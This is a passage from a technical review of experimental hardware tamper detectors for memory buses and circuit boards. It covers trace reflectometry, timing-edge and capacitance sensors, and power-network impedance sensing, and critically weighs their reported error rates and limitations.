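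To decide whether two waveforms come from the same trace, the group multiplies them point by point and adds up the products:

S = Σ x(n)·y(n)

The similarity score is this result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues measured the six traces 8,192 times and scored pairs of waveforms from the same trace and pairs from different traces. The two sets of scores hardly overlapped, and the equal error rate (EER) at room temperature was below 0.06%.

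The group then disturbed the board in several ways. In an electric oven, with the temperature swinging between 23 and 75 °C, the EER rose to 0.14%. Scores for matching traces fell, while scores for different traces stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues had expected a modest effect because heat raises the capacitance of the whole trace together, preserving most of the contrast between points. But heat also slows the wave, which stretches the profile in time. A 0.5% slowdown would delay the far end of the profile by about 17 picoseconds, or one and a half sampling steps.

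Vibration had a larger effect. The EER reached 0.27% when a piezoelectric driver knocked on the board at frequencies swept from 1 to 50 Hz. Xu and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest monitoring several wires at once, which could cut errors exponentially according to their theoretical analysis. That holds only to the extent that errors on different wires are independent, but a knock or a warm room affects all the wires on a board together.

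Placing a high-speed digital circuit next to the line left the EER at 0.06%. The detector samples in sync with the bus, so interference that is out of sync with it averages out, but interference from the chip's own clock does not. In the follow-up paper, Xu and colleagues had to subtract a prominent ripple of this kind from the recorded waveform. Logic circuits caused the ripple by drawing current from the power supply all at once.

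These error rates are limited evidence because they come from only six traces, which form fifteen different pairs. Thousands of repeated measurements show the noise on those six traces, but not how much other traces would differ. All six were also on the same board. A module moved to another server of the same model would be connected to a copy of its old trace, made from the same layout, and two such copies may be harder to distinguish than six traces on one board. Zhang and colleagues' bench study did compare separate boards, but it used a different instrument and a different kind of signature.

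Xu and colleagues report that the detector can authenticate a line or detect tampering within 50 microseconds. It is hard to see how it could measure a detailed profile of the whole trace in that time. At 156.25 MHz, 50 microseconds contain about 7,800 clock cycles. The published profiles cover 3.8 nanoseconds in 340 steps of 11.16 picoseconds. If only a quarter of the bits trigger a sample, the detector makes about six comparisons at each step, and the time needed to move the sampling clock reduces that number further. Six comparisons give only a very rough estimate of a voltage. The similarity score combines every point on the trace, so it may tolerate rough estimates, and a decision could also use fewer steps. Xu and colleagues do not report how many comparisons each decision uses. Detecting a faint tap at one spot would probably require averaging for much longer.

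Fifty microseconds is also long enough for a DDR4 module with 64 data lines, running at the speed mentioned above, to move nearly a megabyte. An encryption key is usually 16 or 32 bytes. The group expects a faster clock to shorten the delay. At 1.2 GHz, the same number of cycles would take 6.5 microseconds, in which the module could still move about 125 kilobytes.

### Swapped chips, soldered wires and magnetic probes

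The similarity score is poorly suited to finding a tap. If a tap changes the waveform by 1% of its overall strength, in a pattern unrelated to the rest, the score of an otherwise perfect match drops by only about 0.00005. For tamper detection, Xu and colleagues instead calculate the squared difference between the enrolled and the new waveform separately at each point:

E(n) = [x(n) − y(n)]²

A local change then appears as a peak, and the position of the peak shows where on the trace the change lies.

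In the first tamper test, the group replaced the receiver chip at the end of the line with another of the same model. The profile changed sharply at about 3.5 nanoseconds, near the end of the record, where the echo from the far end of the line should arrive. The difference between the two nominally identical chips produced a very large peak. This is encouraging for detecting substitutions, but a legitimate repair would also set off the alarm.

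For the wiretap test, the group soldered a wire to a trace and connected the wire to an oscilloscope. This produced a large and obvious change.

The magnetic probe altered the waveform only slightly, but the squared difference showed distinct peaks above the background. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 5×10⁻⁷, low enough to detect the probe and also the other attacks, which caused larger peaks. They give no unit for the threshold, but if the waveforms are in volts, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.7 millivolts.

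These tests show that the circuit can register all three kinds of tampering, including a probe that makes no contact, but not how reliably. The group published before-and-after waveforms for each attack but no rate of missed taps or false alarms at the threshold of 5×10⁻⁷. They also reported no tamper tests in the oven or under vibration. The magnetic probe changes the profile only slightly, and heat or vibration could change it more. The detector would then either raise false alarms or need a threshold too loose to catch the probe.

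The EER of 0.06% measures how well traces are identified, not how well taps are detected, so it does not fill this gap. The group's patent application, *Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture* (2023), blurs this distinction. One of its claims covers a method of detecting an impedance change with a probability of approximately 1 and an EER below about 0.06%, but the application cites the same 8,192 measurements of six traces, all made without taps.

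### From the custom board to a single chip

The prototype's logic uses only 71 registers, which store one bit each, and 124 lookup tables, the small configurable blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic. Counters take up about 80% of these resources. These counts exclude the analogue parts on the custom board: the comparator, the coupler, and the resistor and capacitor that shape the reference wave. A year later, in the paper that introduced their simpler phase-shift detector, Xu and colleagues described the 2020 method as complicated to implement and named the external components as an obstacle to wider use.

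The follow-up reflectometer by Xu and colleagues replaces those components with a pair of ordinary FPGA pins, which already have a comparator between them. One pin sends a test pulse and receives its echo, while the other supplies the reference voltage from the rising edge of an internal clock. The timing of that edge varies slightly from cycle to cycle. Because the voltage is rising at the time, this timing jitter makes the reference voltage fluctuate. The fluctuation was 8 millivolts, compared with less than 1 millivolt of thermal noise, so the jitter replaces the triangular wave.

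The new arrangement also deals with two defects of real comparators. Their inputs are never perfectly matched, which typically shifts the switching point by a few millivolts, and many need a clear voltage difference before their output changes. The FPGA compensates for both by adjusting where the sample falls on the rising clock edge.

Putting everything on one chip increased the logic to 1,945 lookup tables and 1,594 registers, about 16 and 22 times as many, respectively, as in the 2020 prototype. This version of the reflectometer sends its own pulse, 0.6 volts high and 1 nanosecond long, so the pin cannot carry data during a measurement. It can test only one trace of a differential pair at a time, and it has a blind spot while the pulse is leaving the chip. The group presents it as a tool for checking signal quality in installed equipment and did not test whether it could detect tampering.

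The group tested the reflectometer on a 193 cm HDMI cable. It detected the connector, the far end of the cable and two places where the group had bent the cable, with a spatial resolution of about 5 cm and a voltage resolution of 80 microvolts. The echo from the far end arrived 19.46 nanoseconds after the echo from the connector. At the group's stated wave speed, that delay gives a length of 180 cm, about 7% too short.

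Measuring this precisely takes a long time. Xu and colleagues give the number of repetitions per point as 1,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, but their formula yields the precision they state only with 100,000. At 5,600 points per waveform and 10 nanoseconds per sample slot, a complete measurement would then take 5.6 seconds. Even with 1,000 repetitions it would take 56 milliseconds, more than a thousand times the 50 microseconds reported for DIVOT. A check lasting several seconds could still catch an interposer fitted overnight, but it would interrupt bus traffic, which DIVOT was designed not to do.

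The US National Science Foundation supported further work with a $600,000 grant to Tao Wei and Qing Yang from October 2020 to September 2024, according to the University of Rhode Island. According to the award abstract, as reproduced by the academic database Neurotree, the project would design, build and test a version of DIVOT integrated into a chip's input and output circuits, and the resulting designs were likely to be published or transferred to the computer industry. The 2021 reflectometer was one product of the grant. In *Introducing DIVOT*, a poster about the project, Wei and Yang still described the transfer to industry as a hope and suggested the links between chiplets, small chips that share one package, as a future use.

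As of late 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a replication of the DIVOT experiments, and the group does not appear to have published tests of a purpose-built chip. No company appears to have announced a product that uses the method, though Shenzhen Dapu Microelectronics paid for part of the 2020 research under a contract with the university.

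## Experiments that watch signal edges on working links

A full echo profile shows where on a trace a tap sits, but an alarm only requires detecting a change. A tap's capacitance delays passing signal edges, and a chip can measure that delay with simpler parts than a reflectometer needs. In May 2021, a year after DIVOT, Xu and colleagues presented such a detector on the clock line of a working DDR4 memory bus. Researchers at Columbia University and Intel have since built capacitance sensors into custom chips.

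### A flip-flop balanced between 0 and 1

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, which it copies from its input on each tick of its clock. If the input is changing at that moment, noise determines which value the flip-flop stores. Chip designers call this metastability and normally try to avoid it, but Xu and colleagues used it to measure timing at very fine resolution.

Their detector sits beside the bus transmitter. An input buffer converts the voltage on the outgoing line back into a 0 or 1. Pins that both send and receive data already contain such a buffer. The DDR4 clock runs on a pair of traces with opposite signals, so its buffer switches when the two voltages cross. A probe on either trace shifts the crossing point. The buffer's output passes through an adjustable delay to the flip-flop, which samples it in time with the system clock.

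When the system starts, the detector adjusts the delay until the flip-flop outputs 1 on about half of the rising edges, and it saves that setting. From then on it counts the 1s, M, over a fixed number of edges, N, which is 10,000 in the prototype:

ρ = M / N

If an attachment makes the edges arrive later, the flip-flop more often samples the line before it has risen, and ρ falls. If the edges arrive earlier, ρ rises. A sudden change in either direction triggers the alarm.

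If the timing noise has a standard deviation of 1 picosecond, a shift of 0.1 picoseconds moves ρ from 50% to 46%, a change about eight times the chance variation in a count of 10,000. Only small shifts can be measured this way, because a shift of 3 picoseconds already takes ρ almost to 0% and looks the same as a shift of 30 picoseconds. To find the size of a large shift, software has to step through the delay settings until it finds the new balance point.

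The group built the detector into the memory controller of an FPGA board with an ordinary Micron memory module of four DDR4 chips. The clock ran at 1.2 GHz and the data lines at 2,400 million transfers per second. The only change to the bus connection was to make the clock pins bidirectional, so that the controller could read back its own output. A memory test program ran throughout the experiments to confirm that the bus still worked normally.

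The delay moves in steps of 2.44 picoseconds. On the untouched bus, ρ made its transition between the neighbouring settings of 156 and 159 picoseconds. The nearest setting can be up to half a step, or 1.22 picoseconds, from the true balance point. In that worst case, if the noise were again 1 picosecond, ρ would start at about 11% or 89%, where a small shift changes it only half as much as it would at 50%.

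### Interposers, a probe and freeze spray

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues inserted two different interposers, one at a time, between the board and the memory module. Each moved the transition to a different delay setting.

They then touched the clock line with the active probe (100,000 ohms, 0.6 picofarads), first next to the nearest memory chip and then at the far end of the line, where the terminating resistors are. Both contacts shifted the transition significantly. The distribution of ρ at a fixed delay of 156.2 picoseconds also changed.

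The position of the probe matters because the sensor is at the transmitter, where a distant probe's echo can only affect a later edge. A simplified model shows how the effect depends on when the echo arrives. Assume that the line is matched at both ends, that the clock has become a smooth sine wave, and that the probe touches one trace of the pair. The shift at the transmitter is then about

Δt = (C·Z0/4)·cos(4πd/λ)

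Here C is the probe's capacitance, Z0 is the impedance of one trace, d is the distance to the probe, and λ is the wavelength, 12.5 cm at 1.2 GHz. On a 50-ohm trace, the 0.6 picofarad probe shifts the crossing point by up to 7.5 picoseconds, either late or early depending on the probe's position. At points spaced 3.1 cm apart, the probe causes no shift.

A detector that needs a shift of 1 picosecond would miss this probe only in blind spots covering less than 3 mm of every 3.1 cm, but it would miss a 0.1 picofarad probe along more than half the line. The problem is probably milder in practice because a real clock has sharper edges than a sine wave, and the extra frequencies in those edges have blind spots in other places. Tests at two positions aren't enough to show how much milder. A sensor at the receiving end would avoid the problem but would have to go into the memory module.

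In the last experiment, the group imitated the start of a cold boot attack by cooling the module with freeze spray while the memory test was running. The edge shifted abruptly, and ρ moved away from its usual distribution at the fixed delay setting.

In this test, the detector effectively measured the module's temperature. This is somewhat useful, because a machine sprayed with coolant while running has time to erase its keys. But the detector would have no power if the attacker cut the power just before spraying.

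The change in temperature moved the edge without any probe on the bus, so a shifted edge does not prove that a probe is present. Xu and colleagues look for abrupt shifts, which should distinguish a touch or a spray from the slow warming of a server. They did not test the detector across an ordinary range of operating temperatures. A detector that keeps adjusting its balance point for slow drift could also adjust to a near-field probe that an attacker lowers slowly towards the board.

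The group published distributions of ρ from one board and one module, but no alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or rate of missed taps. If the detector counted every clock edge, it would complete about ten billion readings a day. If each bad reading raised an alarm, keeping to one false alarm a day would require an error rate of about one in ten billion, far lower than such a test can measure.

Like the arrangement proposed for DIVOT, the prototype monitored only the clock, so it would probably miss a wire soldered to a data line. Data lines are harder to monitor because the memory chip drives them during a read, so a detector that relies on the controller's own edges could measure them only during writes.

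### Detectors that interrupt the bus

Attempts to detect probes by their effect on timing began with the microscopic wires inside security chips. In *Detection of probing attempts in secure ICs*, Manich, Wamser and Sigl (2012) proposed the probe attempt detector (PAD), which is based on a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that generates its own repeating signal. PAD compares the wires of a bus with one another instead of with a stored reference.

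*The Low Area Probing Detector as a Countermeasure Against Invasive Attacks* (Weiner, Manich and colleagues, 2017) describes how PAD sends the same repeating signal down all the wires at once. At the other end, logic gates compare the signals and output a pulse whenever two of them differ. A probe delays the signal on its wire, so each edge produces a pulse as long as the extra delay. The pulses drain a capacitor that PAD charged at the start. If the capacitor's voltage drops below a threshold sooner than normal, PAD raises an alarm. Draining the capacitor adds up many tiny delays, much as the DDR4 detector adds up 10,000 samples.

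The wires can't carry data while they carry PAD's test signal. Xu and colleagues point out in their DIVOT paper that PAD has to switch between normal use and surveillance, so it can't monitor a bus continuously. An attacker who can tell when PAD is monitoring could, in principle, connect the probe only at other times.

Later detectors used simpler circuits but still interrupted the link. Weiner and colleagues replaced the capacitor with a comparison of signal arrival times on two wires. The circuit delays one wire and checks that its signal arrives second, then repeats the test with the other wire delayed. On an untouched pair, each wire's signal arrives second once. If a probe adds more delay than the circuit does, the probed wire's signal arrives second in both tests. Software can repeat the test to reduce the effect of noise.

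Moghadas Tabatabaei Zavareh (2024), in *Sensors for Data Bus Protection*, returned to the ring oscillator. In test mode, this design disconnects the bus from its data and closes each wire into a loop of inverters. The frequency of the loop is

f = 1 / (2ϕ·ΣC)

where ΣC is the total capacitance that the inverters drive and ϕ is a constant of the chip technology. A probe therefore lowers the frequency by its share of the total capacitance. In simulation, the design could detect a probe of 20 femtofarads, or 0.02 picofarads.

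That threshold is ten times lower than the best reported for a board-level sensor, but the comparison is misleading. On a wire with a total capacitance of 1 picofarad, a probe that adds 20 femtofarads lowers the frequency by 2%. A 15 cm board trace has about 20 picofarads, so the same probe would raise its capacitance by only 0.1%, which a small change in temperature could easily hide.

Comparing neighbouring wires helps with temperature, because heat slows all of them together. It also makes probing a chip with needles harder to hide. The attacker would have to load every protected wire equally, and Weiner and colleagues note that a probe station has little room for so many needles.

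On a circuit board, an interposer can load every line nearly equally because it adds about the same length of copper and the same contacts to each one. A detector that compares only neighbouring lines might therefore detect a single soldered wire but miss a complete interposer. The DDR4 detector compares each line with earlier measurements of the same line, which lets it detect the interposer but makes it sensitive to drift. A board could use both comparisons, but its traces would need closely matched lengths or a stored correction for the differences.

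A method from 2020 uses the memory chip itself as the sensor. It comes from A. Oksman's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *A Method for Detecting DRAM Bus Tampering*, as described by Xu and colleagues. When a processor writes to memory, the strobe normally arrives near the middle of each bit, where the voltage is steady. Oksman deliberately misaligned the strobe and the data, so the chip sampled some bits at the wrong moment and stored wrong values. The pattern of errors depends on the exact timing and shape of the signal edges. The method could detect an interposer between a memory chip and an FPGA board by analysing these errors statistically.

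In effect, the memory chip does the job of the flip-flop in the DDR4 detector. It samples each edge after the edge has crossed the whole line, so the measurement does not depend on when an echo arrives. The method also covers the data lines, which carry the secrets. But it measures the timing of the data relative to the strobe, so an interposer that delayed both equally and barely changed the shape of their edges would have little effect on the errors.

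According to Xu and colleagues, the whole system has to stop during the test, which rules out continuous monitoring. Any program that wrote to memory during that time would risk having its data corrupted. A server could run the test at startup, before it loads any secrets, and catch an interposer fitted while the power was off, but this would not protect it against a probe attached later.

### Capacitance sensors on custom chips

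An FPGA is convenient for experiments, but a processor maker would want a sensor small enough to place beside every pin. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented one in *PACTOR* for a four-channel link between two chips, with each channel running at 2.5 gigabits per second. They made the chip in a 28-nanometre process. The work came from Mingoo Seok's laboratory at Columbia, with co-authors from Intel.

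PACTOR connects to the board traces between a processor and its memory and periodically scans them for added capacitance. It can detect a change as small as 0.5 picofarads, according to the IEEE Spectrum article *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024). On a 50-ohm line with matched ends, that much capacitance delays an edge by about 12.5 picoseconds, or 3% of the duration of one bit at this speed. The active probe in the DDR4 experiment, at 0.6 picofarads, would be just above the detection limit.

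The first version of this circuit was also sensitive to temperature, raising false alarms when it was hot and missing real probes below room temperature. Moore points out that a skilled attacker could exploit this. Cooling the machine before touching the bus would have been enough to avoid detection. The team added a temperature sensor that selects one threshold above room temperature and another below it.

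A temperature sensor on the chip can correct for changes in the chip's behaviour, but the board may be at a different temperature. In the freeze-spray experiment, Xu's group cooled the memory module, and the edge shifted at the controller on the other side of the connector. A sensor inside the controller might have registered very little change. An attacker could heat or cool the board with a heat gun or freeze spray to cause false alarms until the operator stopped trusting the detector, or perhaps to cancel part of a probe's effect.

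The successor, TinyPAD, has a reported minimum detectable capacitance of 0.2 picofarads on a link running at 8 gigabits per second per lane (Li, Wan and colleagues, *TinyPAD*, 2026). The chip is made in a 16-nanometre process, operates from −40 to 125 °C, and supports lines with a total load of up to 82 picofarads.

Ordinary board trace has a capacitance of 3 picofarads per inch, so 0.2 picofarads is equivalent to less than 2 mm of trace. That much added capacitance would delay an edge by about 5 picoseconds, or 4% of a bit at the new speed. The improvement should let the sensor detect many contact probes and soldered stubs that PACTOR would miss. It probably helps little in detecting a near-field loop, which adds hardly any capacitance.

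The sensor has to ignore a maximum load of 82 picofarads, which by the figures used above for a 15 cm trace corresponds to about 60 cm of copper, or to a shorter trace with several chips on it. On a 20-picofarad line, a 1% drift in capacitance would equal the smallest detectable probe. To stay reliable over a range of 165 degrees, a detector therefore has to handle changes in the line as well as in its own transistors.

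TinyPAD takes up 166 square micrometres of silicon per lane. *Physical Attack Detection and On-Demand Protection for Hardware Security*, the 2026 Columbia thesis, describes what appear to be the same two generations of detector. The earlier one uses a regenerative comparator, which amplifies a small voltage difference into a clear 0 or 1 through positive feedback. The later one is fully digital. Its detection core occupies 36 square micrometres, and supporting circuits presumably take up the rest of TinyPAD's 166. Sensors for 64 lanes would together cover about 0.011 square millimetres, a negligible part of a server processor, so silicon area is no longer a serious objection to watching every line.

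Sensitivity is harder to judge, because a designer can usually lower the minimum detectable capacitance by averaging for longer or accepting more false alarms. The figure of 0.2 picofarads therefore means little without a detection time and an error rate. The same applies to PACTOR's 0.5 picofarads, for which Moore gives neither the scan interval nor the error rate. The two chips are good evidence that the sensor can be small and work at gigabit speeds, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave over a year in a data centre.

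### Protection that waits for an alarm

The Columbia group intends its detectors to trigger a defence, not just notify an operator. When PACTOR finds a probe, it activates what the group calls a protection engine, which might, for example, tell the processor to start encrypting its traffic. The thesis calls this strategy "detect-then-protect". A low-power sensor stays on all the time, and the resource-intensive defence runs only during an attack.

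The argument for this is that serious physical attacks are rare, so a machine with constant protection uses power and time on a defence it almost never needs. According to Moore, Mao Li of the Columbia team told the conference that protection triggered by detection causes less delay and uses less energy than protection that is always on. The delay and energy use of encryption are a particular problem on a memory bus, where every read and write would have to pass through the cipher at full speed. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most products therefore protected only part of the memory.

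The strategy also makes false alarms less disruptive. If encryption slows a machine by 10% and false alarms keep encryption on 1% of the time, the average slowdown is only 0.1%, so the designer can set a sensitive threshold. That would not be practical if every alarm erased the machine's keys, which is closer to one of the responses Weiner and colleagues suggest for chips that hold highly sensitive data.

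The same group at Columbia applies the idea to glitch attacks, in which someone briefly disturbs a chip's clock or supply voltage to make it compute a wrong result. The group's thesis describes a detector that quickly stops the processor's clock in response to a glitch. *GUARD*, an article on a 28-nanometre chip, also combines a glitch detector with protection on demand. The approach suits glitches well because stopping the chip in time can keep the wrong result from doing harm.

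But the machine can't take back data that an eavesdropper has already recorded. On a lane running at 8 gigabits per second, a 256-bit encryption key passes in 32 nanoseconds. If the sensor scanned the line once a millisecond, up to a megabyte could cross that lane between scans. A probe touching the bus as a key passed would capture it before any alarm. More frequent scans reduce the exposure, but they leave less time for averaging, which makes faint probes harder to detect.

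When the alarm sounds, the memory still holds everything the processor wrote before encryption began. To encrypt those data, the processor would first have to read them unencrypted over the tapped bus. At the speed of the DDR4 prototype, reading 64 gigabytes would take more than three seconds, and an attacker who had set off the alarm on purpose could record the whole transfer. It would be safer to erase the sensitive data in place or to encrypt them from the start.

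The strategy also depends entirely on the sensor, because an undetected tap yields everything if encryption waits for an alarm. Constant encryption would limit the same tap to encrypted data and whatever the addresses reveal. The attacker needs only one tap that the sensor misses, such as a near-field probe, a tap on an unwatched line or an interposer that was already there when the detector recorded its reference. A sensor that misses one tap in a hundred could therefore be a valuable addition to constant encryption without being reliable enough to replace it.

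Encryption also doesn't guarantee safety once it is on. In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue placed a passive interposer on the DDR4 bus of an Intel server and recorded encrypted traffic. Keysight describes how WireTap and Battering RAM both defeated the memory's confidentiality and the attestation meant to prove a server is genuine. An alarm that only switched on the same encryption would not have helped, because the attackers could already exploit traffic encrypted that way. To stop them, the machine would have had to halt the memory or destroy its keys, but then every false alarm would take a server out of service.

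## Experiments that sense the board through its power network

A detector on a trace can find taps only on that trace, and a server board has thousands of traces. But the power distribution network (PDN) reaches every chip. It consists of the regulators, copper planes, capacitors and package wiring that supply power to the chips. Its impedance at a supply pin is the ratio of a change in voltage to the change in current that caused it. Designers keep the impedance low, often well under an ohm, so that the voltage stays steady when a chip suddenly draws more current. Adding or removing a part changes the impedance, so several groups have tried to detect tampering by measuring it.

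### Why the impedance varies with frequency

A voltage regulator can correct slow changes but reacts too late to fast ones. Designers therefore place decoupling capacitors near the chips as local stores of charge. A real capacitor also has a little inductance and resistance in its body and connections. If the capacitance C, inductance L and resistance R are in series, the impedance at frequency f is

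|Z| = √(R² + (2πfL − 1/(2πfC))²)

The inductance and capacitance cancel at the resonance frequency, f = 1/(2π√(LC)), leaving only the resistance R. A 470-nanofarad capacitor with an inductance of 1 nanohenry has an impedance of about 0.33 ohms at 1 MHz. At its resonance, 7.3 MHz, the impedance falls to R, perhaps 0.02 ohms. By 100 MHz the inductance has raised it to 0.62 ohms, and the capacitor has little effect. A 47-nanofarad capacitor with the same inductance resonates at 23 MHz. Capacitors of different sizes therefore affect different parts of the spectrum.

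An inductance in parallel with a capacitance instead produces a peak. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik describe the most important such peak, which forms between the inductance of a chip's package and the capacitance of the silicon. With 0.05 nanohenrys and 50 nanofarads, for example, the peak would be at about 100 MHz.

The regulator has the most influence on the power network's impedance at the lowest frequencies. Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, write that parts outside the chip typically determine the impedance up to tens of megahertz, and the chip's own wiring and transistors determine it above that. The package matters most between these two ranges. The boundaries are blurred because a board's power and ground planes form a cavity in which waves resonate. At a wave speed of 15 cm per nanosecond, a board 30 cm wide has its first resonance at 250 MHz.

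The sensor's location also matters. At high frequencies, the package inductance separates a sensor inside the chip from the board, and current flows more easily through the chip's own capacitance. Conversely, an instrument attached to the board measures the board more easily than the silicon.

### A chip that measures its own supply

Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, turned an ordinary FPGA into an impedance meter without changing the board. They loaded it with two circuits. One is a block of logic that does no useful work but draws current, which a controller varies at a chosen frequency. The other is a ring oscillator, which slows down when its supply voltage falls. If the oscillator's frequency is roughly proportional to the voltage, the impedance is

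|Z| ≈ V·(f_off − f_on) / (f_off·(I_on − I_off))

Here V is the supply voltage, and "on" and "off" refer to the current-drawing block. If the block draws an extra 0.1 amperes from a 1-volt supply and the oscillator slows by 0.5%, the voltage has dropped by 5 millivolts and the impedance is 50 milliohms.

The meter repeats this at 152 frequencies from 100 Hz to 588 MHz in a few seconds, with a resolution of 1 milliohm. At high frequencies the FPGA cannot generate a smooth sine wave, so the block switches abruptly on and off. The extra harmonics make the absolute values inaccurate, but a detector only has to detect a change from the enrolled profile. The meter uses 1,459 lookup tables and 963 registers, a little less than the single-chip reflectometer of Xu and colleagues. It is a commercial design that costs $2,000 for a whole family of FPGAs.

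The readings scatter because of noise, so the group compared distributions of readings at each frequency. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one would have to move the readings in one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of n readings, one can sort both, pair them in order and average the gaps:

W = (1/n)·Σ |g_j − t_j|

where g_j and t_j are the sorted readings before and after tampering. If tampering raises every reading by 5 milliohms, W is 5. If it leaves the average alone but splits the readings into two clusters, a comparison of averages finds nothing, while W still rises. The readings did split into two clusters when the group polished a chip's package until metal showed and left it in room light, although their average moved as well.

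The table gives the largest shift in average impedance for each test. All measurements but one are of the network that supplies the FPGA's core.

| Condition | Largest shift | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched board, measured on different days | 1.67 milliohms | 316 MHz |
| Three 470-nanofarad capacitors removed | 3.83 | 1.57 kHz |
| Eight 47-nanofarad capacitors removed | 5.95 | 39.9 MHz |
| Oscilloscope probe across a resistor in the supply line | 6.05 | 53 kHz |
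| Electromagnetic probe above the chip | 13.65 | 285 MHz |
| Chip package partly polished, in the dark | 18.49 | 431 MHz |
| Chip package partly polished, in room light | 19.39 | 389 MHz |
| Three-wire serial cable on an input/output port (input/output supply) | 22.42 | 170 MHz |
| 10-milliohm resistor added to the supply line | 52.08 | 588 MHz |

A single threshold of W = 3 separated the tampered boards from the untouched one without a false alarm. The group chose this threshold after looking at the same data, so its error rate on new boards is unknown. They excluded the oscilloscope probe and the lit package from this comparison because those disturbances were not repeatable. In a separate check, moving an untouched board into a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves, produced a distance below 1.7, so ordinary radio noise seems harmless.

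Some of the shifts are hard to explain by the tampering alone. At 1.57 kHz, three 470-nanofarad capacitors have a combined impedance of about 72 ohms. Removing them from a 0.1-ohm network should change its impedance by at most 0.14 milliohms, but the group measured a change of 3.83 milliohms. Heat from desoldering or sensor drift may have contributed. The group attributes the oscilloscope's effect partly to its resistance in parallel with the board's 10-milliohm resistor, but even a 50-ohm input would lower that resistance by only 0.002 milliohms. The cable is a more likely cause, since it can pick up interference and, as the group notes, act as an antenna. The detector still responded in both cases, but a small battery-powered implant with short leads might not disturb it in the same way.

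Detecting the electromagnetic probe is the most impressive result because the probe touched nothing. Its tip was 0.2 mm wide, and its effect was strongest directly above the part of the chip that held the sensor. Mosavirik and colleagues suggest spreading several sensors across the chip to cover the rest. However, this probe was measuring the chip itself, and a similar probe above a memory trace several centimetres away would be much harder for the same sensor to detect.

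All these tests took place at room temperature. To limit drift, the meter compares the oscillator's active frequency with its idle frequency at every step, which cancels much of the effect of heat on the oscillator. Heat also changes the network itself, so the group proposes enrolling the board at several temperatures. Activity in other chips on the same supply can also cause errors, so the group recommends measuring before the machine boots or accepting a higher threshold. Their later work, BackMon, used a thermal chamber. At several temperatures, an FPGA in a multi-board system could detect the removal of its own fan and heat sink, although neither was electrically connected to the chip.

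### Bench measurements of whole boards

External instruments avoid the limits of an on-chip sensor but can only inspect a board that is out of service. Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing*, summarize an early bench method, ScatterVerif, which sends sine waves into the supply network and records their reflections. The group cut a trace on a development board, added a via, made short circuits and removed parts, and found that different kinds of tampering affected different frequency ranges. They could also distinguish ten genuine boards made in one factory from ten made in another. This helps trace a board's origin, but a reference from one factory may not suit boards from another.

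*PDNPulse* reports the largest set of bench experiments, covering seven board designs and seven types of anomaly. The researchers connected a network analyser to unpowered boards through probes that cost about $20 each, and measured from 300 kHz to 3 GHz. They measured the self-impedance at each point, which is the ratio of voltage to current there, and the transfer impedance between points, which is the voltage at one point divided by the current entering at another. Capacitors hide one part of the network from measurements in another, but transfer measurements can work across them.

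The researchers compared impedance curves using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. Because their speeds can vary, a small sideways shift in a resonance matters less than it would in a point-by-point comparison. Before computing the distances, the researchers took the logarithm of the impedance so that large values at high frequencies would not dominate. They then combined the distances from all the measurement points into one score.

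Adding a small microcontroller to a simple custom board left a dent in the impedance curve near 30 MHz. A 1-ohm resistor in the supply line raised the impedance below 10 MHz from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms. Another test used five normal copies of the Arduino Due, a hobbyist computer board, and five built with three malicious circuits each. Measurements at a single point classified 62% to 91% of the comparisons correctly, depending on the point, while every combination of four points classified all of them correctly.

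Some of the commercial boards were closer to server hardware, including seven computer motherboards of one model from two production lines. Boards from the two lines differed in a single power transistor, and the measurements separated the two groups. Swapping that transistor between boards swapped their curves, which confirmed the cause. Three counterfeit Intel network cards also differed from three genuine ones. This difference was still measurable through the 12-volt power pin of a PCIe slot on an unpowered motherboard, although the motherboard's own power network made it smaller.

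However, in the tests on one FPGA board, two genuine copies with chips from different weeks of production differed more from each other than a genuine copy did from one with a recycled chip. No single threshold could therefore separate genuine boards from those with recycled chips. The researchers propose enrolling several genuine batches and classifying a new board by its nearest neighbours. This worked on 39 boards from three makers of the Arduino Uno, but a buyer has to know every legitimate batch in advance. Enrolling each board separately would avoid the problem. Removing and resoldering the same FPGA gave distances of 2.7 to 11.4, below the threshold of about 100 for a counterfeit chip, so an attacker who did this could go unnoticed at that threshold.

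Such a score does not identify the altered part either. *There's Waldo* (2025) addresses this problem using machine-learning methods that show which features of an impedance signature led to a decision.

*PDNPulse* also reports a detection limit of 1.8 femtofarads, based on a simulation of a part connected between power and ground. This doesn't match the simulation's inputs, which scale a capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads down by a factor of 20,000, giving 45 femtofarads, or 25 times the reported limit. Either value would be remarkable on a real board, but neither shows how small a capacitance could be detected on a signal trace.

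In another simulation from the same work, more relevant to servers, the researchers placed a microcontroller beside a group of decoupling capacitors, whose low impedance masked it. Self-impedance measurements anywhere else on the network were at most 52.3% accurate, little better than chance. Transfer measurements across the microcontroller's location worked better, but accuracy fell to 59.3% between the two ends of the network. Doubling the number of capacitors made detection worse. Server boards need very low supply impedance and carry many capacitors, so an inspector would have to measure at many points.

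### Replacing the trusted board with a simulation

A buyer may have no trusted board to measure as a reference. Saadat Safa and colleagues tested whether a reference computed from the design files could be used instead. They designed a board with 242 components and three supply nets, and measured how its 1.8-volt net reflected signals between 1 MHz and 1 GHz. They started with the bare board, soldered on nine capacitors in stages, and simulated each stage.

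Even the bare board's resonance differed from the simulated one by 17.2 MHz, which the group attributes to impurities in the board material. To allow for such shifts, they compared the curves by dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses one curve to line up with the other, then adds up the remaining differences into a score, which is low when the curves match closely.

For each simulated reference, the board with the same number of capacitors had the lowest score, as the group had hoped. But the board with seven capacitors scored lower against the simulation with five (60.2) than against its own (170). A verifier who expected five capacitors might accept a board with two extra ones, especially if the threshold were loose enough to pass the seven-capacitor board against its own simulation.

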